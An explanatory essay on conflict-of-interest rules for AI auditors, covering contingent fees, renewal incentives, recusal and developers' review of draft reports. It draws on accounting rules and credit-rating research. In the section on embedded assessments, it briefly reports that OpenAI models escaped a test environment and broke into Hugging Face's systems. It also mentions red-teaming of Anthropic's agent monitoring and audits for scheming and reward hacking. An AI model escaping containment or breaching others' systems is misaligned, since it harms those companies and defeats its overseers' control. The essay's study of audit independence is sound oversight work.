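# Conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors: pay, recusal and the developer's right to correct but not suppress findings

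## What an AI audit is and what counts as a conflict of interest

In an AI audit, an outside person or organisation assesses an AI system, or the company that develops it, and reports a judgement. The audit may concern safety (would the model deceive the people running it?), security (could an outsider steal or hijack it?) or fairness (does a hiring tool reject women more often than men?). Customers, insurers and governments want these judgements because they cannot inspect the systems themselves and do not want to rely on the developer's word. But the developer usually picks the auditor, controls what it sees and often pays it. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep the auditor's judgement honest despite these ties.

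People who audit AI have no settled job title, and in the broad sense evaluators, assessors and reviewers are all auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing more narrowly, as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, by people with "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers systems no more than a year behind the best. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the top level the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing work at the first level and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

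METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known bodies in the field, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In its early days it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It later corrected the impression that it had audited them, describing the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or as research collaborations. A nondisclosure agreement covered all of the work, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to deploy. METR's access was also too limited. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further, for instance to bring out hidden abilities) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

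That disclaimer is about how far the work could be relied on. Conflicts of interest still matter, because readers who learn that outsiders tested a model will rely on the testers' judgement whatever the testers call themselves. The old terms were also still in use in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post.

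### Who audits frontier developers

Few organisations can do this work, as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges. Two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, are prominent. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models. Transluce is a research lab that studies model behaviour and builds tools for overseeing it.

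Other organizations specialize more narrowly. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, alongside METR and the consulting firm Accenture.

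Commercial firms such as Accenture may soon make up much the largest part of the field. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Smaller firms have sold security testing and bias audits for longer. OpenAI named one of them, Pattern Labs, among its outside testers in a Future of Life Institute survey of developers (2025). Bias auditors such as ORCAA and BABL AI mostly examine hiring tools and similar products, and their client is often the employer using the tool.

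OpenAI's answer to the same survey also named the American and British government AI safety institutes. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute. A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, which largely removes the money problem, but the access problem remains because it may still need a developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

The newest form of AI audit is the embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for independent evaluators getting employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. The paper dates the first to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety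 group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October.

OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors who do quite different work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
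|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, in order to monitor and debug training runs | Embedded researchers, who write mainly for OpenAI's own staff and also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
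| Transluce | OpenAI's in-house tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating at the task) | Six weeks from early December 2026 |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and thought it plausible that the programme meets OpenAI's pledge under a White House accord. He did not think it met the promise of employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made in September. He also said that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That comparison has some merit. The Frontier Model Forum counts "supplementation", in which outsiders give a developer expertise or extra staff, as one function of third-party assessment, alongside confirming the developer's tests and applying independent methods. A group that supplements a safety team does useful work, but it has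 partly joined the developer that an auditor is supposed to judge.

### One engagement, from contract to report

An engagement is one agreed piece of audit work, with its own scope, access, payment and publication terms. The Transluce pilot is a useful example because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI's influence began before there was a contract. In September 2026 it published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. One of those principles is time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Transluce then negotiated this job between themselves. A developer in that position can pass over an auditor known for harsh reports, and readers of the eventual report would not be able to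 tell.

Transluce and its staff accept no pay from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the most obvious way for OpenAI to influence them. OpenAI does cover the computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and desks. This is hard to avoid because the models may not leave the building, but it means the work depends on the developer's resources.

Deciding what the auditor can access probably gives a developer the most room to shape the findings without editing them. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while reasoning). It also gets selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce may request more during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. As a safeguard, Transluce will publicly report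 what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The other assessors have faced the same limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, the scope of the assignment was also in dispute. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke,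 said OpenAI had treated it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is hard to object to, since these people will see trade secrets. But a developer could use the same power to reject a reviewer it found too probing and give confidentiality as the reason.

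OpenAI receives a draft of the report before release and may request that intellectual property and other non-public information be removed from the published version. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may not publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will read only about released models, while the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Disputes go to OpenAI's point of contact, then to its executives and that committee. The committee is formally independent, but every stage of the dispute process is within OpenAI or its foundation. Transluce will also document its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

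The same applies to developers other than OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues observe that, across the field, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually through one-off contracts that the public seldom sees.

### A risk, whether or not anyone gives in to it

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or a future job, will sway a professional judgement. An auditor who owns shares in a developer has a conflict as soon as she starts testing that developer's model, even if she goes on to write an accurate and harshly critical report. Pointing out the conflict therefore does not accuse her of dishonesty. She also cannot resolve it by saying that the shares didn't influence her, because even if she is right, she is badly placed to know and her readers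 cannot check.

Goodfire is a good test of the definition. Mowshowitz relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Whether Goodfire has a conflict depends on circumstances such as whether an offer remains possible and who at Goodfire would profit from one. The refusal may be evidence of independence, but it does not settle the question. If talks reopened during the assessment, Goodfire would have a conflict even if every researcher on the project ignored them.

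Accountants, who have debated independence for much longer, divide it into two parts. Under their international code of ethics, independence of mind means that the auditor reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider who knew the facts would not conclude that something had compromised that judgement. An auditor can have one without the other, since someone with no ties to a developer may defer to it out of awe, while a former employee may criticise it harshly.

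Conflict-of-interest rules can address only appearance, because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. A contract can forbid shareholdings, and a reader can learn who paid for the computers. The rules therefore regulate circumstances, with the aim of making auditors less biased. They will sometimes exclude an honest person and miss some biased ones.

### Five threats and three rules

The accountants' code sorts the ways in which independence can fail into five threats, and all of them carry over to AI.

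The most obvious kind of conflict is self-interest, where the auditor stands to gain or lose by the conclusion. A small testing firm that gets most of its income from one developer will think about renewing its contract when it words its findings. The benefit doesn't have to be money. Early access to a new model is very valuable to a research group, and METR benefits from free use of models from the companies it assesses, even though it refuses their money. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

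Self-review arises when auditors must judge work they contributed to. Suppose a firm helps a developer design a filter against bioweapons questions, and a year later the developer hires it to test whether the filter holds. A bad result would reflect poorly on the firm's own work. A milder version of this conflict is hard to avoid in such a small field. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI that stress-tested the company's anti-scheming training, and Apollo is now set to assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. Testing a method is much less compromising than inventing it, but a new finding could still cast doubt on Apollo's earlier work.

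Advocacy means promoting the client's position so strongly that the auditor becomes less objective. An auditor who vouches for the model at a product launch, or lobbies with the developer against a safety bill, will find it hard to report a month later that the model is dangerous.

Familiarity is sympathy that grows out of a long or close relationship, and embedding auditors in a company makes it almost inevitable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes how auditors get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents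 are as useless to them as none. Both points seem right, and the threat is hard to remove because auditors learn where to look through the same conversations that lead to friendships.

Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters the auditor from acting objectively. A developer might threaten to sue over a disclosure, or hint that groups whose reports it considers unfair will not get early access to its next model. An unstated threat also counts if the auditor can infer it.

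Three rules address these threats. The first bans contingent fees, which are payments whose existence or size depends on what the auditor concludes. A fuller version also keeps pay from depending on the next contract. This rule targets self-interest and removes one way a developer could intimidate an auditor. The second rule is recusal, which means that a conflicted person steps aside from all or part of an engagement. It addresses self-review, familiarity and advocacy, as well as self-interest arising from personal stakes such as shares or a job offer. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors address some of these conflicts through disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are fixed intervals between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order.

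The third rule lets the developer read the draft and point out factual errors, but not rewrite or block the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues treat the right to correct as fairness to the company and the ban on suppression as protection against undue influence. The ban is the main defence against intimidation, because a developer's displeasure matters less when the finding is sure to be released. It also stops a developer from editing a critical report into an endorsement.

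Compared with the Transluce pilot, the three rules cover pay, part of staffing, and the steps from draft to publication. They don't cover who chooses the auditor and barely cover what the auditor can see. An auditor could take no fee, send only staff without ties to the developer, and keep full control of the text, yet still have been chosen because the developer expected a lenient audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

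## Fees that depend on the result

A fee is contingent if the developer would owe the auditor a different amount for the same work had the auditor reached the opposite conclusion.

A fixed fee passes this test because the developer owes the same amount, for example $80,000, whether the auditor finds the model safe or dangerous. An hourly fee usually passes too, since an auditor who pads the hours earns the same extra money under either conclusion. It fails if the developer can end the contract at will, because an auditor who reports a problem in the first week could lose the remaining pay over that finding.

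A bonus for speed can depend indirectly on the result, even if its terms refer only to the date. A critical report usually takes longer to finish than a clean one because the developer may dispute it line by line. If the bonus depends on when both sides accept the final text, an auditor who finds nothing is more likely to earn it. Basing the bonus on when the auditor hands over the first draft removes much of the problem.

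### The bans in financial audit

The most precise definition of a contingent fee is in Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). A fee is contingent if "no fee will be charged unless a specified finding or result is attained", or if the amount is "otherwise dependent upon the finding or result". That covers a sliding scale as well as all-or-nothing payment. Fees may still vary with the complexity of the work. The definition excludes fees set by a court or other public authority and, in tax matters, fees that depend on the results of court proceedings or a government agency's findings.

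Under the ban in paragraph (c)(5), accountants lose their independence if they supply an audit client with "any service or product" for a contingent fee or commission, or accept such a payment from the client. The ban applies both during the period the accounts cover and during the audit. Because it covers "any service", a firm that audits the accounts for a fixed fee loses its independence if it also does the client's tax planning for a share of the savings. A similar rule for AI would stop an auditor from testing a model for a flat fee while selling security advice to the same developer for a success fee.

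The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies, has its own version of the SEC's rule. Rule 3521, in the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, also covers the firm's affiliates and any contingent fee that the firm receives from the client "directly or indirectly". It drops the SEC's exception for tax matters, which tightened the rule in practice because firms often used contingent fees in tax work, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Ethics and Independence Rules* (2006).

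The international code of ethics for accountants is stricter about audits than about other services. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), bars firms from taking a contingent fee for an audit, whether directly or through an intermediary. A parallel rule covers other assurance engagements, in which an accountant gives outsiders a conclusion about something other than a set of accounts. These engagements are the closest match to an AI audit, and an accounting firm that gave such a conclusion on a developer's safety claims would already fall under the rule.

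The code allows some contingent fees for other services to an audit client, such as tax advice, but not if the fee is material to the firm or the outcome depends on a judgement about a material amount in the audited accounts. Some commenters on the 2021 revision, including two members of the Monitoring Group of international regulators, wanted to ban all contingent fees for these services because they thought even an immaterial one aligns the firm's interest with the client's. IESBA kept the rule, partly because it was already cutting back the services firms could sell to audit clients.

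The SEC's *Office of the Chief Accountant* (2004), a letter from its chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, also raises the worry about aligned interests. Suppose a firm gets 30% of the tax its advice saves an audit client. The firm and client then have a "mutual financial interest" in a large saving, but the firm must also judge whether the client's tax figures are right. Nicolaisen rejected the argument that a tax authority's possible review makes the fee acceptable. If the authority can reduce the saving, the firm has even more reason to side with its client.

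Most AI auditors are not accounting firms, so these rules do not bind them, though the EU's Digital Services Act has a similar fee clause for auditors of the largest online platforms.

### The argument for a ban

Carried over to AI, the case for banning contingent fees has six premises:

1. Readers rely on an audit because they cannot check the system themselves. It helps them only if a bad system would have received a bad report.
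2. A contingent fee pays the auditor more for one conclusion than for the other.
3. AI audits leave a lot to judgement, such as which tests to run, how long to keep trying and what counts as a serious failure. Money can therefore affect the conclusion.
4. Fear of exposure is not reliably strong enough to outweigh the money.
5. Auditors cannot reliably cancel out its influence by trying to be fair.
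6. The developer can buy the same work for a fixed fee, so a ban costs little.

I find it hard to see how anyone could reject the premises about readers, incentives and judgement.

The claim that banning contingent fees for auditors would do little harm needs more defence, because such fees have good uses elsewhere. A lawyer who charges only for a win lets a poor client sue and has a strong incentive to win. Readers of an audit do not want the auditor to have a similar incentive to give a pass. A better argument for contingent fees is that a start-up may have no money until a certificate brings in customers. But the auditor can solve that problem by letting the start-up pay in instalments on fixed dates, whatever the audit finds.

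That leaves exposure and good intentions, where most of the real disagreement lies.

### When honesty pays

In a simple model, an auditor gains B by issuing a false favourable report instead of an honest unfavourable one. Someone exposes the falsehood with probability q, and exposure costs the auditor L in lost clients, damages and repaid fees. On average the false report is worth B − qL to the auditor, who therefore has a financial incentive to be honest only if B is less than qL.

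Suppose a false report earns the auditor B = $200,000 but carries a q = 5% chance of losing L = $2 million. The expected loss, qL, is $100,000, so the false report leaves the auditor $100,000 better off on average. With the other two values unchanged, the auditor would lose money on average if q rose above 10%, L rose above $4 million, or B fell below $100,000.

A ban on contingent fees reduces B, the auditor's benefit from pleasing the developer. If the $200,000 was due only on a pass, replacing it with a fixed $200,000 removes the whole sum from B, because the auditor now gets it either way. B still includes any other benefit, chiefly the hope of repeat business. If that hope is worth $60,000 (also an invented figure), the auditor is now $40,000 better off being honest. If it is worth $150,000, the ban is not enough to make honesty the better choice financially.

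By the same arithmetic, a small contingent fee can be harmless. A $30,000 bonus for a pass, with nothing else at stake, would not outweigh an expected loss of $100,000. IESBA tolerates immaterial contingent fees for side services on roughly this logic. A flat ban still makes more sense for the audit itself, because the fee is written in the contract while q and L are guesses. A rule that allowed contingent fees below qL would leave the auditor and the developer to estimate q and L themselves.

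Both numbers could easily be low in AI. Few outsiders can repeat a test on a confidential model, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone tries. A small firm cannot lose more than it has. If its assets and expected future profits total $500,000, then L is $500,000 whatever damages a court might award, and at q = 5% the expected loss is only $25,000. A large consultancy has more to lose, which counts in its favour, but the partner who signs the report may bear little of the loss.

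The model leaves out conscience and assumes that a false report is a lie somebody could later prove. Real distortions are likely to be milder. An auditor might stop looking after three days instead of five, or call a failure "rare" when "occasional" would be fairer. The risk of exposure does little to deter such distortions, because nobody can prove them and the auditor may not have noticed making them.

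### Why integrity may not be enough

Many auditors would find the model insulting. They would not sell a conclusion for $200,000, and their professions both train members to resist pressure and punish those who give in. If most auditors are like this, a ban on fees that depend on the result addresses a rare problem.

The usual reply is that honest people can be biased without knowing it. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" to describe how professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested the idea in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

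The first experiment used 139 working auditors from one of the Big Four firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five problems with no clear answer under the accounting standards. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others, a statistically significant difference. Their own valuations also favoured the company, but not significantly.

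No money depended on the answers. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". It is striking that an imaginary client influenced them at all. But the problems had no right answer, so we cannot tell from the experiment which group was biased. The participants working for the investor may have been too harsh.

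The second experiment compared appraisals with an expert valuation. It put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same file on a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their own side on the price. Each then gave a private appraisal that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible and were offered an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

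Sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some got a fixed $9. Some got $3 plus a share that grew as their client's deal improved, which is a contingent fee. Others got $3 plus up to $10 in "future business", with the amount chosen by the client afterwards. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private appraisals, and agents on the fixed fee were biased too.

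In the third experiment every agent got a fixed $9, but some knew their clients better than others. Some pairs never met, some sat side by side exchanging paperwork, and some chatted for a few minutes first. The gap between the two sides appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and how well agent and client knew each other made no significant difference. 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

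These results are strong evidence against the view that integrity is enough to keep auditors impartial. People who had clear instructions to be impartial, and who stood to earn money for accuracy, were still biased by a role they had played for less than an afternoon. However, the agents began as advocates, which an auditor should never do. The experiment with professional auditors is therefore the closer parallel, and its effect was much smaller.

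The experimenters expected contingent pay to add to unconscious bias, but their results do not show that it did. Their suggested explanation is that people who can tell themselves they said something for the money feel less need to believe it. The test could also have missed a moderate effect, because only a few dollars were at stake and there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay scheme.

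The case for the ban therefore rests mainly on the model's argument that fees that depend on the result tempt auditors to misreport deliberately. A fixed fee removes most or all of that temptation, but the auditor still works for somebody, and in these experiments that was enough to produce bias.

### Hard cases

A fee charged only if the product passes is a textbook example of a contingent fee. The fee is still partly contingent if a certifier charges $20,000 for the assessment and another $60,000 for issuing the certificate, because a developer whose product fails never pays the $60,000. The certifier can avoid this problem by charging every developer $80,000, whether or not its product passes.

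"Value added" fees, which a client pays on top of the agreed price because it was pleased with the work, are harder to classify. According to Nicolaisen's letter, such a fee falls outside the SEC's ban if the client decides on it freely after the work has ended and no agreement provides for it. Any prior understanding, even "a wink and a nod", makes the fee contingent, and so does waiting to pay until some event shows whether the advice succeeded. Nicolaisen added that even a wholly voluntary payment could damage independence, since the firm wants it to be large and the client can withhold it. An AI developer's unprompted grant to a nonprofit auditor soon after a favorable report would raise the same concern, particularly in a field so small that the two sides would hardly need to signal an understanding in advance.

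Payment on publication is neutral only if the developer can't hold a report back. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish, but don't tie payment to publication. If a contract did both, an auditor with a harsh report might never be paid, so the fee would in effect depend on the findings. The IESBA code for accountants has a sensible remedy. It treats overdue fees as a possible source of self-interest and generally expects the firm to collect them before it issues its report.

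Shares that an auditor owns in the developer are not a fee, so the definition does not cover them, but they have much the same effect. If an auditing firm owns $1 million of a developer's stock and a damning report would cut the share price by 5%, then B is at least $50,000. (These numbers are invented too.) Other rules deal with shareholdings, including those of individual staff. If the developer pays the auditor in shares, however, their value depends partly on the report even when their number is fixed, so on a fair reading of the SEC's wording the amount of the fee depends on the finding.

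Free computing credits are not a contingent fee if the auditor gets them regardless of what it finds. They become one, paid in kind, if the developer adds to them after a favourable report or cuts them after a harsh one. How much unconditional credits threaten independence depends on what they are for. Credits that the audit uses up, as in Transluce's pilot, are an expense that the developer covers, and they leave the auditor no richer. Credits that the auditor can spend on its own research are closer to income. METR uses free tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would affect more than its ability to do the next audit.

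A bounty, which a developer pays to outsiders for each flaw they find, is an unusual kind of contingent fee. It meets the SEC's definition because the amount depends on the findings. But it rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, so the common concern that the auditor will go easy on the client does not apply.

The model helps to explain why bounties can work anyway. Bounties tempt people to report flaws that do not exist, but the developer will normally try to reproduce a flaw before paying for it. For an invented flaw, q is therefore close to 1, and a false claim earns nothing. Bounty hunters still have reason to split one flaw into three, exaggerate its severity, and look for whatever is quick to find and easy to count. The developer also has a reason to rule that a genuine flaw does not qualify.

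Nobody earns a bounty by concluding that a system is safe. If hunters report few flaws, the system may have few, or the reward may have been too small to keep them looking. Bounties are therefore a good way to collect flaws but a poor way to pay for an overall judgement. A developer can sensibly offer bounties and also commission an overall judgement, provided that whoever writes it gets a fixed fee and no share of the bounties.

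### What AI auditors and developers say about pay

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidised use of its models or both, and some decline it. The company says that payment never depends on an assessment's results. That is the right rule, but outsiders have little way to check that OpenAI follows it. The contract excerpts OpenAI published with this statement cover publication and confidentiality, not pay, and one defines the agreement's terms as confidential. An assessor bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fee terms.

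METR and Transluce avoid the question of contingent fees by taking no payment from the developer, though both accept computing resources. METR also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. With a ban on fees alone, a developer's wealthy staff could still reward a friendly auditor with gifts. Besides donations, METR earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Transluce applies its refusal of payment to its staff as well, because paying the person who writes the report could do as much harm as paying the organisation.

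Commercial auditors usually need to be paid, so they rely on a promise in the report that their fees don't depend on the result. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) is a typical example. HackerRank sells tests for job candidates, and the audited system examines webcam images for signs of cheating. In a letter, the lead auditor states that the fees are for assessing compliance and that "payment of fees is unrelated to the decision rendered". The auditor also claims independence as defined by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law on corporate accounting, and by ForHumanity, an organisation that certifies AI auditors.

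BABL AI certifies a system only if it passes, and HackerRank's system passed every part of the audit. That is compatible with the promise, as long as HackerRank would have owed the same fee after a failure. The letter does not give the amount or the payment schedule, so readers have to trust the auditor on this. Brundage and colleagues want to make disclosure of such financial relationships mandatory. For contingent fees, publishing the payment clause would be enough, and the auditor could black out the price.

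## Renewals, future access and other business with the developer

An auditor on a fixed fee earns the same this year whatever it finds, but the developer still decides whether to hire it again next year. If a favorable report makes rehiring more likely, the auditor earns more on average by writing one.

### What a renewal is worth

Suppose an auditor makes $150,000 a year from one developer after costs, and after each renewal the developer has a 0.8 probability of renewing again the next year. A renewal then brings the auditor $150,000 in the first year, an average of 0.8 × $150,000 in the second, 0.8² × $150,000 in the third, and so on, for an expected total of $150,000 / (1 − 0.8) = $750,000.

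Suppose also that the developer renews 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after a critical one. The favourable report is then worth 0.4 × $750,000 = $300,000 more to the auditor, although the contract contains no bonus. (These figures are only illustrative, like those in the earlier model.) In general, the pull towards a favourable report is

(p₁ − p₂) × m / (1 − r),

where m is the yearly profit from the client, r is the chance of keeping it in each later year, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of renewal after a favourable and a critical report.

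This pull is part of B, the auditor's gain from a false favourable report. In the earlier example, the expected loss from exposure was $100,000, a third of the pull. Honesty then pays only if the auditor expects a critical report to lower its chance of renewal by less than about 13 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If r is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the pull doubles to $600,000, so a more loyal client is a greater threat. If the auditor discounts future income at 10% a year, the pull falls to $220,000. It falls much further if the auditor can quickly replace the client, because m should count only what the client brings in beyond the auditor's next-best work. Some AI auditors may be protected in this way, since few organisations can do the work. But there are also few frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one cannot easily find another.

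The two renewal chances are the auditor's own guesses, so a developer that would never punish a harsh report can still influence an auditor who fears that it might. Brundage and colleagues argue that separating pay from results is not enough, partly because the auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings.

### Evidence from bond ratings

The history of credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, shows what can happen when the assessed party starts to pay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the ratings the two agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

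While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the bond market cannot explain the rise, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The higher ratings lowered the bonds' interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

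The comparison with Moody's doesn't rule out some other change at S&P in 1974, such as a new method or better information from issuers. But Jiang and colleagues found that the rise was confined to bonds with a greater potential conflict, as indicated by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A new rating method could have produced that pattern, but it would be quite a coincidence.

The study can't establish whether S&P's ratings became less accurate, because they may have been too harsh while investors paid. Investors aren't always neutral either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Investors who want those yields benefit from a better rating because it lets them get around rules on how much capital they must hold against risky bonds.

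The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) goes further and defends charging issuers. It argues that this gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the potential conflict of interest. Part of its evidence is that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This is weak evidence against rating inflation, because an agency can rank bonds in the right order and still rate all of them too high. Readers of an AI audit will often care less about how a model ranks than about whether it is safe enough to use.

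The size of the effect may not carry over to AI audits, for two reasons. First, an issuer that pays for a rating today may bring more bonds to rate next year, and the study does not separate the influence of the current fee from that of hoped-for future fees. Second, a default publicly tests a bond rating, whereas a lenient AI audit may never face a public test. Still, the study examined working professionals with real money at stake, which the laboratory experiments on auditor bias did not.

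### Why a ban would not work

A reward through renewal may not appear in any document, and the developer may never have mentioned it. This makes it harder to detect than an explicit bonus, which anyone who can read the contract can find.

Developers also need to be able to change auditors, because an auditor may be slow, overpriced or careless with secrets, or may lack the expertise to test a new kind of model. A rule against dropping an auditor after a critical report could let a weak auditor protect its job by writing one.

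The alternative is to ban only dismissals that punish a finding, but then somebody has to prove the motive. Suppose 100 developers each receive a critical report. Twenty are vindictive and drop their auditor half the time, for 10 dismissals. The other 80 drop theirs 10% of the time for ordinary reasons, for 8 more. A regulator that penalised all 18 developers would be wrong about 8. A long record could reveal a pattern at one company, but frontier developers have hired too few auditors to have such a record.

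The practical remedies therefore apply regardless of motive. They limit when the developer can drop the auditor, require the developer to explain its decision, or reduce what the auditor stands to lose.

### Longer contracts, reasons and rotation

A developer could sign a three-year contract that it can end only for listed causes, such as a leak or poor work, and never over a finding. Reporting an unwelcome finding in the first two years would then be much safer for the auditor, though the developer may remember it when deciding whether to renew. The third report would be riskier, because the next renewal is worth three guaranteed years. If the client is as likely as before to stay for three years (0.8³, or about 51%), the auditor's financial incentive to soften that report is about $369,000, compared with $300,000 under yearly contracts.

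The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of evaluation organisations, including METR and Transluce, that sets shared standards. The more than 100 people who signed its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want developers to shield embedded evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including through funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence that the money will continue. A developer could provide that confidence by paying the whole multi-year fee into escrow at the start.

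OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research last only weeks or months. Short pilots are sensible while nobody knows how embedding will work, but they mean an assessor may be writing its report while the developer is deciding whether to continue.

A long contract may leave the developer stuck with an auditor whose expertise has gone out of date, and a secure auditor may put in less effort. The developer could also exploit the list of causes for dismissal, for example by handing over documents late and then dismissing the auditor for missing the deadline. Somebody outside the company would have to rule on such disputes. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disagreements over access, and the same mediator could handle dismissals.

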